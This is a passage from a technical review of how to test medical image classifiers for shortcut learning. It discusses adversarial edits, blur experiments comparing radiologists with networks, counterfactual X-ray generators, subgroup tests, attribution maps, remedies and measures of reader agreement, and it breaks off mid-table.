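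In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) produced edits of this kind for everyday photographs. He searched for changes that altered one network's answer but not those of ten others trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. The edits worked on the target network 98.6% of the time, but they produced the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time on a newly trained network not used in the search. Ordinary PGD edits worked 99.6% of the time on the target and 52.1% on the new network.

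Nakkiran then repeated the stricter relabelling experiment, in which every edited image in a class takes the same wrong label. A new network trained on ordinary PGD edits gave the correct label for 23.7% of unedited test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. A network trained on his own edits was correct for only 2.5%. It gave 75.9% of the photographs the wrong label assigned to their class in training, so it had learned from what was visible in the pictures. His edits therefore contained almost nothing that could help classify new images.

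Nakkiran also built a task whose data had no non-robust features, by any definition he considered reasonable. The images were all black or all white, with slight random noise in the pixels, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can solve this task and resist very large edits. But when he trained a deep network until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changing each pixel by 0.5% of the distance from black to white flipped the network's prediction for almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the images, the network was robust. Labels taken from radiology reports also contain errors, so a medical classifier could become fragile in the same way if its developers train it until it fits those errors.

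In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that adversarial edits can come from bugs, but claimed that some edits reverse useful features, so removing every bug would not make networks robust. They also noted that Nakkiran's edits neither transferred to other networks nor taught a new network anything useful, which strengthens the link between transfer and learned features. The two positions are therefore closer than the papers' titles suggest. Both imply that a flipped prediction in a medical classifier is not enough by itself to identify the cause.

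Other critics asked how much the relabelling experiment had shown. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that faint robust features in the edits could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. The stricter version avoids this problem because its visible features point to the wrong answer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the stricter version and obtained 33.4% accuracy, so the basic finding held up.

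Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. A network can learn an arbitrary pattern planted in its training images, so a pattern's usefulness to one network does not make it a real property of the subject. They built sets of photographs containing only robust or only non-robust features, then trained networks on them in four ways. One used labels, and the other three used tasks that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image or removing noise.

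Li and colleagues divided each network's accuracy by its accuracy with the original photographs. Under the least favourable method, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307 on CIFAR-10. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. "Shortcut" has a wider meaning here than in medicine, because the experiment does not involve evidence of disease. A faint texture that is real evidence of a tumour could also be hard to learn without labels.

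In the same study, adversarial edits transferred well between networks of different designs trained in the same way, but poorly between networks of the same design trained in different ways. An edit that flips the output of a label-trained chest X-ray classifier but has no effect on one built without labels could still have reversed something the first classifier learned.

### How often small edits exploit a bug

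To estimate how many edits are bugs, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starts and measured how much each edit changed the copies' average output. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the output changed as much as it typically does between two real images from the original and the new class. The results below are for CIFAR-10 photographs and count successful edits with values under 0.05.

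| Largest change to a pixel value | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% | – |
| 3/255 | 32.3% | – |
| 5/255 | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% | 26.1% |
| 16/255 | – | 18.1% |
| 32/255 | – | 2.3% |

For an ordinary network, about half of the successful edits of one grey level (1/255) barely affected the retrained copies, while nearly all the successful edits of eight grey levels did affect them. The exact shares depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.01, 23.1% of the one-level edits barely affected the copies, compared with 64.3% with a cut-off of 0.10. Crawford and colleagues think that bugs and reversed features lie on a continuum.

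They also found that bugs are easily undone. When they randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured images edited to fool the target network but not its copies, the target network returned to its original answer for about 86% of them. Images with ordinary PGD edits kept their new label about 95% of the time after the same treatment.

Ma and colleagues' edits to medical images were no larger than one grey level, the size at which bugs were most common on photographs. Crawford and colleagues tested only small photographs and pictures of house numbers, so we don't know whether the same share of medical edits are bugs. Many medical edits transfer to other networks, which is evidence against their being bugs in a single network. But Bortsova and colleagues found that edits to retinal photographs and chest X-rays transferred better when both networks had started from ImageNet weights. Two such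 networks could share a weakness that came from everyday photographs rather than from the medical images.

The training data alone may not determine the features either. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt photographs to contain only robust features and reported that ordinary training on them produced robust networks. Crawford and colleagues later found much less protection. Under edits of up to 8/255, accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. They argue that a robust feature can contain many useful non-robust ones, which a network may learn instead during ordinary training. What counts as a feature therefore depends partly on how a network processes the image.

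Overlap between features could also explain a divergence, without a shortcut or an isolated bug. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the idea that a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions. The features then have to overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. Suppose 50 features each add 0.1 to a network's "pneumonia" value for every unit they rise. Raising one by 0.2 adds only 0.02, but raising all 50 by 0.2 adds 1. Ordinary images seldom activate so many overlapping features together. An adversarial search can look for that combination, and every feature in it could be real evidence of some disease.

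Gorton and Lewis studied feature overlap in small artificial networks that pass 100 features through 20 internal units. Increasing the overlap generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In ResNet-18, an image network of realistic size, they could not control the overlap and showed only that an indirect measure of it improved with adversarial training. They write that no explanation of adversarial edits is widely accepted. Their evidence makes overlap a plausible contributor but doesn't show how much of the problem it accounts for.

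Even if a flip does reverse a learned pattern, half of the fourth step remains unproved, because the pattern may be evidence of disease. For instance, Mouton and colleagues' relabelling experiment on medical images could not separate useful tissue texture from scanner noise.

### Ten radiologists and nine levels of blur

Makino and colleagues published one of the best-controlled comparisons of clinicians and classifiers under the same edit in 2022. Ten radiologists read the same 720 screening mammography exams, covering 1,440 breasts, and marked each breast as containing a malignant lesion or not. A program randomly assigned each exam to one of nine blur levels. One level had no blur, and the other eight ranged from 0.17 to 4 mm on the breast. Each of these eight levels reduced detail of the stated size to about 61% of its original strength and weakened finer detail more.

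Each radiologist read each exam only once, because remembering a sharp version could have influenced the reading of a blurred one. Makino and colleagues trained five networks of each of two designs and ran every network on all 720 exams at all nine levels. The radiologists produced 7,200 readings in total, while the five networks of each design produced 32,400.

No radiologist had read an exam at every level, so the raw readings could not be compared directly. Makino and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the probability of the answer "malignant" is

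P = 1/(1 + e^(−(b + μ + γ + ν)))

The term *b* depends on the subgroup of the lesion, such as microcalcifications, and μ on the individual case. The term γ depends on the blur level and its effect on that subgroup, and ν on the individual reader's tendency with that subgroup. The model was fitted separately to radiologists and networks. If the terms for an unblurred case add up to 0.4, the probability is 0.60. If blur contributes −1, the total becomes −0.6 and the probability falls to 0.35. In an obvious case with a total of 3, the same blur lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.88. Because the case and the reader have their own terms, the effect of blur can be estimated separately from how easy the case is and how cautious the reader is.

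They measured confidence and how well the answers separated malignant from non-malignant cases. For confidence they used γ, which shows how far blur moved the answers towards "not malignant". For separation they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. If 70% of malignant cases and 20% of the others score above some threshold, and no other threshold gives a larger gap, the statistic is 0.5.

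Blur lowered the networks' confidence and separation on soft tissue lesions (masses, asymmetries and distortions of the breast's structure) but had almost no effect on the radiologists. On microcalcifications, it lowered both measures for the networks and the radiologists. Both network designs showed these patterns. Makino and colleagues conclude that networks and radiologists use different features for soft tissue lesions, and that the result for microcalcifications is inconclusive.

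This is a divergence between groups. No radiologist read two versions of the same exam, so the study can't show how often an individual radiologist changed a reading. Earlier research had found that radiologists notice simulated blur from about 0.4 mm of movement, and five of the eight levels were above that. Makino and colleagues report that their conclusions hold without the three milder levels. As a group, then, the radiologists kept their readings of soft tissue lesions despite blur that they could probably see.

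The main weakness of the evidence is the small number of cancers. Only 62 of the 1,440 breasts were malignant, and only 30 cases were malignant soft tissue lesions. Ten readings of each of these 30 cases give 300 readings, or about 33 at each blur level. If radiologists detect around 60% of such lesions, a comparison of two levels has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points, so a finding of "almost no effect" is consistent with a moderate effect.

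The model also includes a prior that each effect is probably close to zero, which pulls estimates toward zero when data are scarce. This could make the radiologists look steadier than the networks, because the networks supplied far more data. It is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since an effect on radiologists was still detectable for microcalcifications, where there were only 26 malignant breasts.

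### Which parts of the image the networks used

Seven radiologists also read 120 unblurred exams, including all the malignant ones. In each breast they judged malignant, they marked up to three suspicious regions per view. Makino and colleagues then blurred only the marked regions, only the rest of the image, or the whole image, and ran the networks they had trained on unblurred images.

For soft tissue lesions, blurring outside the regions that radiologists marked as suspicious reduced separation about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring inside them had a smaller effect. For microcalcifications, mild blur inside the regions had about the same effect as mild blur everywhere, so the networks relied mainly on those regions. When the blur was severe, blurring the surroundings as well reduced separation further.

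These results suggest that much of what the networks responded to in soft tissue cases lay outside the places radiologists would examine most closely. But the area outside a few boxes is much larger than the area inside, so blurring it changes far more of the image. The networks had also not been trained on partly blurred mammograms, which could explain some of the effect. And the surrounding tissue could contain evidence of cancer that radiologists do not use.

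The 2020 preprint called the fine detail that networks used for soft tissue lesions "spurious". It speculated that this detail was the lesions' borders, and that radiologists depend more on the bright area inside. A lesion's border is part of the lesion, so a classifier that uses it is using evidence of disease, even if that evidence is fragile. The guess also fits poorly with the marked regions, since most borders should lie inside them. The 2022 version says only that the features are different.

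Researchers could test the border explanation without editing any images. Dense breast tissue often hides the borders of lesions, so if the explanation is right, the networks should do worse on soft tissue lesions in women with dense breasts.

### Retraining on blurred mammograms

Makino and colleagues repeated the blur experiment with networks trained on images blurred as much as the test images. On soft tissue lesions, these networks separated malignant from non-malignant cases about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images. The original loss in performance therefore came mainly from unfamiliar input, and the networks did not need the fine detail. On microcalcifications, training on blurred images helped only slightly, so blur had removed information that the networks could not replace.

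The result for soft tissue lesions weakens the inference that a model uses different features from radiologists when its results diverge from theirs. The networks trained on sharp images may have used fine detail because it was available, then failed when blurring removed it. Or they may have used much the same broad shapes as the radiologists, but processed them in a way that blurring disrupted. Retraining shows what information is sufficient for the task, but it cannot distinguish between these explanations because it produces new networks, which may use different features from the original ones.

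The weakness matters in practice whether or not the classifier uses a shortcut. A classifier trained only on sharp mammograms may fail on a blurred one that radiologists can still read, and patients do move during imaging, which causes blur. Adding blurred images to the training set may be enough to fix this. But if the classifier were relying on a scanner's markings, adding blurred images from the same scanners might not fix the problem.

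### How pooling can hide a divergence

When Makino and colleagues combined microcalcifications and soft tissue lesions, radiologists and networks appeared about equally sensitive to blur. They describe this as Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship found within subgroups disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. The table below shows how this can happen, using invented numbers of cancers detected.

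| Cancers | Radiologists, sharp | Radiologists, blurred | Classifier, sharp | Classifier, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with microcalcifications | 40 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| 50 soft tissue lesions | 35 | 35 | 35 | 25 |
| All 100 | 75 | 55 | 75 | 55 |

In the bottom row, the radiologists and the classifier each lose 20 detections when the images are blurred. All of the radiologists' lost detections are microcalcifications, but half of the classifier's are soft tissue lesions that the radiologists still detect. A safety test that reported only the totals would show no difference between them.

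The remedy has limits, because each division leaves fewer cases per group. Makino and colleagues combined masses, asymmetries and distortions because there were too few of each to analyse alone, so a difference among those three could still be hidden. Researchers should choose the groups on medical grounds before seeing the results, because with enough ways of dividing the cases, some group will show a divergence by chance.

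### Shortcuts that small edits miss

Conversely, a classifier can pass every test with small edits and still depend entirely on a shortcut. For example, a classifier might answer "pneumothorax" whenever it detects a chest drain. If 75 of 100 patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, and 25 of 100 patients without a pneumothorax have a drain, the classifier is right for 150 of the 200 patients. If it detects drains reliably, changing each pixel by one grey level will not flip any of its answers. Yet it misses all 25 patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain.

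The melanoma classifier that Winkler and colleagues tested used a visible shortcut, surgical skin markings, which an edit too small to see would not remove. According to Makino and colleagues' summary, the markings increased the classifier's false positive rate by 40%.

Flip rates are a poor way to rank classifiers by their use of shortcuts. If adversarial training made a network flip less often but depend more on drains, a test with small edits would make it look safer than a network trained normally.

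### What a divergence establishes

By itself, a divergence shows that the classifier's answer depended on a difference between two images that did not change these clinicians' readings. That is enough to report a weakness, whether or not the cause is a shortcut, because someone could exploit it deliberately. If the edit resembles ordinary blur or noise, the weakness could also cause errors in routine use.

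To attribute the flip to a shortcut, researchers have to deal with the other explanations, each of which calls for different evidence.

| Other explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The edit removed a real sign of disease that clinicians cannot see | The altered signal does not predict biopsies or follow-up at other hospitals |
| The classifier reacted to an unfamiliar kind of image | Untargeted changes of the same kind and size rarely flip it, and it still flips after training on such images |
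| The edit exploited a bug in one network | The edit also flips retrained copies, including some with different pretraining, and survives slight rotation or cropping |
| The edit activated many overlapping features | Changing one named property, and nothing else, is enough to flip the answer |

Evidence from edited images also does not show whether the pattern matters in ordinary use. A classifier might be very sensitive to a pattern that hardly varies between real X-rays, so the pattern would rarely decide a diagnosis. *Natural Jammers* (2026) makes a related point about everyday photographs. According to the paper, the prevailing view is that non-robust features are spurious shortcuts, but two earlier studies of these features relied on deliberate edits. The paper identifies unedited test photographs that robust networks classify better than ordinary ones do, and argues that non-robust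 features mislead the ordinary networks on these photographs.

In medicine, the equivalent evidence would be that, among patients with the same disease status, errors on unedited images correlate with a particular property, such as a drain, a scanner or a skin marking. An adversarial edit seldom identifies such a property, because it usually changes thousands of pixels in a pattern with no obvious meaning. Researchers who suspect a shortcut have to name the property and then test it directly.

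## Direct tests for shortcut features

To test directly for a shortcut, researchers choose a specific property, such as the presence of a chest drain, the scanner used or the patient's sex. They vary that property while holding the disease fixed and measure how much the classifier's score changes. If the classifier doesn't use the property, its score should stay about the same.

Researchers can vary a suspected shortcut feature by editing an image or by comparing patients who differ in that feature. Editing keeps the patient the same but may change other features of the image. Comparing patients avoids unintended edits, but the patients may differ in other ways. For example, patients with a chest drain may be sicker than those without one.

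An editing test needs a control edit, which passes the image through the same software but leaves the tested property unchanged. Suppose a healthy X-ray scores 0.30 for pneumothorax. It scores 0.55 after an image generator adds a drain, and 0.45 after the same generator redraws it without one. The drain then accounts for 0.10 of the rise (0.55 − 0.45), and the redrawing accounts for the other 0.15. Without the control, the drain would seem to account for the whole 0.25.

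### Adding one disease to a healthy X-ray

A counterfactual image is a real image with one chosen property changed and the rest meant to stay the same. RoentMod, which Cooke and colleagues introduced in September 2025, produces counterfactual chest X-rays from written instructions such as "right upper lobe mass". It adds noise to the original X-ray, then uses RoentGen, a generator trained on MIMIC-CXR, to remove the noise in a way that fits the instruction. Adding more noise allows the result to differ more from the original.

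Cooke and colleagues took 100 X-rays with no documented finding and prompted RoentMod to add each of eight diseases in turn, producing 800 edited images. Two readers, who did not know the prompts, read 400 images each. They judged 745 of the 800 (93%) realistic. Six of the diseases appeared in 89% to 99% of the images that were supposed to show them. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, which appeared in only 76% and 70%.

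The 93% is probably too high, because readers did not have to rate realism and the researchers counted an image as artificial only if a reader's optional notes said so. The set also contained no real X-rays, so the study could not measure how often these readers would have called a real one artificial. It also could not measure agreement between the two readers, because only one of them saw each image.

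The researchers then ran the edited X-rays through four pretrained models: two DenseNet classifiers and two foundation models, ElixrB and Ark+. In all four, adding one disease raised the scores for others. Ark+'s scores changed least overall, but adding a lung mass raised its scores for all findings by 20 to 58 percentiles. Cooke and colleagues conclude that these models use the presence of one disease as a shortcut for others.

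However, the edits sometimes added more than one disease. For most of the other diseases, 35% to 50% of the images also showed an enlarged heart that had not been requested. This happened in 92% of the images meant to show fluid in the lungs, where an enlarged heart is medically plausible. If an edit meant to add a hernia also enlarges the heart, a higher score for an enlarged heart is correct, but a higher score for fluid in the lungs might be a response to the heart rather than the hernia. Cooke and colleagues also compared the models' scores with how often the readers saw each finding. This comparison helps identify scores that rose correctly, but it can't show which of two added diseases raised the score for a third.

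The percentiles also make it hard to judge how much the rises matter, because they show where an image's score ranks among the model's scores for the whole dataset. If most X-rays score close to 0 for hernia, a rise from 0.01 to 0.03 could move an image up many percentiles without changing the model's answer.

### Changes that readers cannot see

Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their edited images may contain subtle changes that readers cannot see, so the test is again open to the problem of adversarial edits. A counterfactual image is meant to link a change in the score to one named property, but the generator redraws the whole X-ray. Changing each pixel by one grey level can flip a classifier's answer if the changes line up with the classifier's weights, and readers can't rule this out by judging whether the image looks realistic.

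RoentMod does not search for a classifier's weaknesses, so any traces it leaves should usually have less effect than an adversarial edit of the same size. But their effects may not mostly cancel out like those of random noise, because a generator can leave a similar trace on every image and push the scores in the same direction each time. Both foundation models tended to predict fluid in the lungs whichever disease the researchers had added. This could be a shortcut, or the redrawing could leave a faint haze that the models wrongly classify as fluid. Redrawing the same X-rays without adding a disease would help distinguish these explanations.

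The generator may also have learned associations from its training data. RoentGen was trained on images and reports from one Boston hospital. If patients there with fluid in their lungs were usually imaged on a particular portable machine, RoentGen might also add that machine's noise pattern when instructed to add fluid. If a classifier then reacted to the noise, the researchers would identify the fluid as the shortcut instead of the noise.

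### Changing the view of an X-ray

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) tested pleural effusion classifiers that they had deliberately encouraged to use the X-ray view (PA or AP) as a shortcut. In a PA X-ray, the beam passes through the patient from back to front, usually with the patient standing. In an AP X-ray, it passes from front to back, often because the patient is too ill to stand.

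Their generator, RadCF, treats an image *x* as the product of its recorded properties *a* (view, sex, age and effusion) and everything else about it, *u*:

x = f(a, u)

To change the view, the program works out *u* from the real image, replaces the view in *a*, and applies *f* again with the same *u*. The result should show the same patient from the other view. In practice, *u* still contained information about the original view. In one version of the generator, a simple classifier could recognise that view from *u* with an AUROC of 0.967, where 0.5 is chance.

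Xing and colleagues trained effusion classifiers on NIH X-rays at ten levels of bias linking view to effusion. At the weakest level, 9.9% of the AP images and 17.9% of the PA images showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% and 81.0% at the strongest. Changing the view of every test image flipped 11% of the answers at the weakest level and 47% at the strongest. The 11% isn't a true baseline, because view and effusion were still linked at the weakest level. Xing and colleagues call the rise monotonic, but its rank correlation was 0.94 rather than 1, so some levels were out of order.

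As a control, the researchers altered the original images without a generator, by mirroring them, shifting them slightly or changing their colour values. The flip rate after these changes stayed flat across the ten levels, so the more biased classifiers were not simply more sensitive to alterations in general.

This control cannot show whether the classifiers reacted to traces left by the generator. However, the same generator edited the images for all ten levels, so a constant trace could explain the rise only if it affected the more biased classifiers more. The rise with bias is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than any single flip rate. Redrawing each X-ray with its view unchanged would have been a closer control. Xing and colleagues measured how similar such redrawn images were to the originals, but did not report whether the redrawn images flipped the classifiers' answers.

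The edits may also have changed the disease. Separate classifiers used to check the edits found effusion status unchanged in only about 73% of view edits, compared with 81% of sex edits and 83% of age edits. Some of the mismatches must be the checking classifiers' own errors, since their AUROC on real images was 0.86 for PA views and 0.81 for AP views. But the lower figure for view edits means that changing the view may have altered effusion more often than changing sex or age did. If an edit did alter effusion, a flipped prediction could have been correct.

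The results of automatic checks like this can vary widely with the classifier used. On the same images, six public classifiers gave RadCF success rates from 32.0% to 47.2% for adding or removing effusion. The study reports no check by radiologists.

Xing and colleagues argue that accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut when the test images share the training bias. Their classifiers' AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, which would not reveal that changing the view could flip almost half the answers. But ranking the most biased training images by view alone gives an AUROC of 0.96. The classifiers' much lower values suggest that the test images did not fully share the bias. If so, the decline in AUROC was itself a warning, although only the view changes identified the cause.

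### Comparing real patients

Subgroup tests hold the suspected shortcut constant by comparing only patients who share it. Suppose a classifier is meant to predict from a microscope image whether a tumour has a BRAF gene mutation. The mutation is more common in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. The table gives invented numbers for 1,000 tumours.

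| Tumours | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 with MSI | 100 | 100 |
| 800 without MSI | 40 | 760 |

A classifier that recognised only MSI would have an AUROC of 0.80 on all 1,000 tumours. It would give every tumour in the same row the same score, so its AUROC within each row would be 0.5.

In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, March 2026), researchers at the University of Warwick applied this kind of test to more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. Accuracy fell substantially when they looked only at high-grade breast cancers, for example, or only at tumours with MSI, according to *AI Cancer Tools Risk “Shortcut Learning”*, a press release republished by Technology Networks. The release does not give the size of the fall.

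They also compared the models with tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. For certain tasks, grade alone gave about 75% accuracy and the models reached just over 80%, so the models added little to information that pathologists already had. The models may not have used grade itself, because other features could have given similar accuracy.

Performance can also fall within subgroups for reasons other than a shortcut. Tumours in the same subgroup are more alike, which can make them harder to rank even for a classifier that uses the right evidence. Grade is real evidence about the cancer but is not specific to a BRAF mutation. Whether using it counts as a shortcut depends on whether the user wants the best guess about the mutation or a replacement for a molecular test.

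A more demanding version of the test reverses the link between the property and the disease. Müller and Berens trained a classifier on CheXpert images in which 95% of patients followed a link between sex and pleural effusion. Its AUROC was 0.79 on both the ordinary test set and a set with no link between sex and effusion. On a set with the link reversed, it fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

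### Attribution maps and probes

An attribution map highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a classifier's answer. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method that compares these maps across three models. The first is the classifier under test. The second performs the same task but was trained on data in which the suspected shortcut, such as the patient's sex, was not linked to the disease. The third predicts the suspected shortcut itself.

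For each model, OSCAR proceeds as follows:

1. It makes an attribution map for every test image and divides the map into regions.
2. It ranks the regions of each image by their average importance.
3. It takes the median rank of each region across all the images.

Regions that matter for both tasks will rank highly in all three models, so OSCAR removes the part of the pattern that the balanced model can explain. It predicts the tested classifier's ranks from the balanced model's ranks and keeps the differences, *e*<sub>T</sub>. It does the same for the model that predicts the property, which gives *e*<sub>S</sub>. The result is a partial correlation:

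ρ = correlation(e<sub>T</sub>, e<sub>S</sub>)

A high value means that where the tested classifier departs from the balanced one, it tends to favour the regions that reveal the property.

Achara and colleagues tried this on CheXpert with a training set of 10,000 images. In 9,950 of them, the patient was either a woman with an effusion or a man without one. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for a ResNet-50 classifier and 0.76 to 0.80 for an Inception V3-based one. It fell towards zero as the researchers added more images that didn't fit this pattern. The image regions behind the correlation were spread across the X-ray. This may reflect the shadow of breast tissue, although the researchers caution that the models may not work this way.

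OSCAR can detect a shortcut that people cannot see if the data record the property it depends on. It shows where a classifier's evidence may lie but not what the evidence is. A chest drain and the pneumothorax it treats can occupy the same region, so the classifier could be using either when that region is highlighted. The method also requires aligned images and attribution maps that reflect what the model does. Cooke and colleagues cite studies in which one type of attribution map hardly changed after researchers replaced a model's weights with random ones.

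Achara and colleagues also tested the maps by reducing the influence of the suspected regions and measuring accuracy in the worst-performing group of patients. On X-rays, accuracy in that group rose from 25.9% to 30.3% for ResNet-50 and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% for Inception V3. For a ResNet-50 that classified hair colour in photographs of faces, where the cues to gender are confined to fewer regions, the same method raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 20.8% to 74.8%. Because the effect on X-rays was small, it is uncertain how well OSCAR located the shortcut there.

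Probing tests whether a classifier's internal values contain information about the property. In the same study, a probe could predict sex almost as well from the balanced ResNet-50 (AUROC 0.909) as from the biased one (AUROC 0.924), but the balanced model was much more accurate for its worst-performing group. A successful probe therefore shows that a shortcut is available to the classifier, but doesn't show that the classifier's answers depend on it.

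| Test | What researchers need beforehand | Can it catch shortcuts that people cannot see? | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images | A named property and a generator that can change it | Yes, but readers cannot check the edit | The generator changes something else as well |
| Subgroups or a reversed link | A record of the property for each test patient | Yes | The patients differ in other ways |
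| Attribution maps (OSCAR) | A record of the property, a balanced training set and aligned images | Yes | One region contains both the shortcut and the disease |
| Probing | A record of the property and access to the model's internal values | Yes | The model contains the information but does not use it |

All four tests require someone to name the property first, so they will miss a shortcut that nobody has thought of unless it happens to occur alongside a named one.

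### Remedies judged by the same tests

Retraining on counterfactual images gives a classifier examples in which the property changes and the disease does not. Cooke and colleagues trained a classifier on 65,315 real X-rays from the NIH and 136,000 synthetic ones. They report AUROC gains of 3% to 19% in internal tests, and of 1% to 11% in external tests for five of six diseases. After retraining, adding one disease to an image also raised the classifier's scores for other diseases much less than before. But RoentMod produced both the synthetic training images and the test images, so the classifier may partly have learned to discount the traces RoentMod leaves in images.

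The classifier had also learned a reverse shortcut. Because each counterfactual image contained only one requested disease, the classifier tended to score a second disease too low when one was present. This could be worse than the original fault for a patient with both a lung mass and fluid around the lungs.

Xing and colleagues used one version of their generator for training and another for testing. The table gives their results at the strongest bias, which come from a different experiment than the ten-level test.

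| Training method | Answers flipped by changing the view | AUROC, real images | AUROC, images with the view changed | AUROC gap between AP and PA, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 59.3% | 0.703 | 0.531 | 0.084 |
| Copies of the rare combinations | 46.8% | 0.734 | 0.581 | 0.030 |
| Cropping, rotation and similar changes | 65.5% | 0.714 | 0.528 | 0.036 |
| Counterfactual images | 11.5% | 0.712 | 0.683 | 0.071 |

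Counterfactual training worked far better than the other remedies on images from the generator. On real images, copying the rare combinations gave a slightly higher AUROC and a smaller gap between the views. The two versions of the generator may leave similar traces, so part of the fall to 11.5% could come from the classifier's familiarity with those traces. The differences on real images are also uncertain because results varied considerably between the five rounds of training.

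Feature disentanglement tries to keep the disease and the suspected property apart inside the network. Müller and Berens had a network reduce each image to four numbers, two for predicting the disease (*z*₁) and two for predicting the property (*z*₂). Training then minimised

penalty = classification error + λ × dependence(z₁, z₂)

where λ sets how strongly the method discourages the two pairs from carrying the same information. They compared several measures of dependence, with and without rebalancing, which repeats images of the rare combinations during training. The table gives AUROC on test sets with the link reversed. The eye scans carried an artificial noise pattern as the shortcut for drusen, deposits under the retina.

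| Training method | Effusion, with sex as the shortcut | Drusen, with noise as the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing only | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Distance correlation only | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information only | 0.85 | 0.97 |

For effusion, rebalancing alone did about as well as the best disentanglement methods. A probe could still identify sex from *z*₁ with 67% accuracy after rebalancing, compared with 54% when the researchers added distance correlation. The extra information about sex made almost no difference to the AUROC, which fits Achara and colleagues' finding that a model can contain this information without relying on it. For drusen, disentanglement seemed to help, although the result for rebalancing alone varied by 9 points between training runs.

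Rebalancing worked much better here than copying images did for Xing and colleagues, who had only 31 AP images with an effusion at the strongest level of bias. Repeating so few images adds little variety, and the two studies also measured success differently.

Prevalence calibration is the adjustment that Kina and Petersen applied to the scores of their chest drain classifier in September 2026. It converts a score *r* from a group in which a proportion π of patients have the disease to the score it would have if the proportion were π*:

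r′ = (π*/π)r / [(π*/π)r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π))(1 − r)]

If π* is 0.5, a score of 0.75 for a patient with a drain and a score of 0.25 for a patient without one both become 0.5. Two patients whose lungs look equally suspicious then get the same score, even if only one has a drain.

After the correction, their DenseNet classifier had the same AUROC whether drains accompanied the disease or its absence, but its AUROC dropped sharply where they accompanied the disease. The correction worked less well for MedImageInsight, a foundation model. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.73 where drains accompanied the disease and rose from 0.64 to 0.90 where they accompanied its absence. A classifier that ignored drains should do about equally well in both cases, so the correction seems to have gone too far and made a drain count as evidence against the disease.

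Kina and Petersen also tested a method that needs drain labels only during training. It builds the direct test into training by adding a penalty when the average score differs between patients with and without drains who have the same disease status. With MedImageInsight, it gave AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.89, so it also overcorrected, though by less.

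## Kinds of agreement and how to calculate them

Claims about edited images, such as that a clinician's reading "stayed the same" or that a classifier "disagreed with radiologists", usually depend on some measure of agreement. Such phrases can refer to four different comparisons, and high agreement on one does not imply high agreement on the others.

| Comparison | Safety question |
|---|---|
| A clinician with their own earlier reading | How often does this clinician's answer change, with or without an edit? |
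| Clinicians with one another | Is there a settled clinical reading for an edit to preserve? |
| A classifier with clinicians | How often would the classifier contradict the people who use it? |
| A clinician or a classifier with the reference standard | How often is the answer wrong? |

Pal and colleagues' figure of 95.9% compares a clinician's readings before and after an edit. It does not show whether a second clinician would have agreed with either reading, or whether either was correct.

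Clinicians can agree with themselves much more than with one another. In *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy*, Zanchi, Richard and colleagues (2020) had three radiologists read scans of 50 patients twice, at least three weeks apart, once from a standard set of images and once from a simplified set. Agreement was measured with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For Schmorl's nodes, small dents where disc material has pushed into a vertebra, a radiologist's own two readings had a kappa of 0.87, even though the images differed. Two radiologists reading the same standard images had a kappa of only 0.25. With only one of these radiologists, a test would have shown very stable readings but not that a colleague would often have read the same scan differently.

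Agreement also depends on the finding. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* (Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi, 2026) compared two radiologists' readings of 377 chest X-rays of patients with tubes and catheters. Their kappa was 0.92 for whether a Swan–Ganz catheter (a tube passed through the heart into the lung artery) was present, but 0.29 for whether a feeding tube was in the wrong place.

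A conventional classifier normally gives the same score every time it receives the same file, so a flip after an edit must come from the edit. Models that generate text may choose their words partly at random. Güzel and colleagues ran three such models three times on the same 50 X-rays. GPT-4o's average kappa between its own runs was 0.15 to 0.47, depending on the device it was asked to find. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was steadier on three of the four devices, at 0.79 to 0.85. If GPT-4o's answer changes after an edit, it might also have changed on a second run of the original, so a test has to measure this variation too.

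### Raw agreement, kappa and AC1

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two readings give the same answer. Suppose a clinician reads 100 X-rays before and after an edit and gives the same answer for 96 of them. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Rare finding | Common finding |
|---|---|---|
| Yes both times | 2 | 48 |
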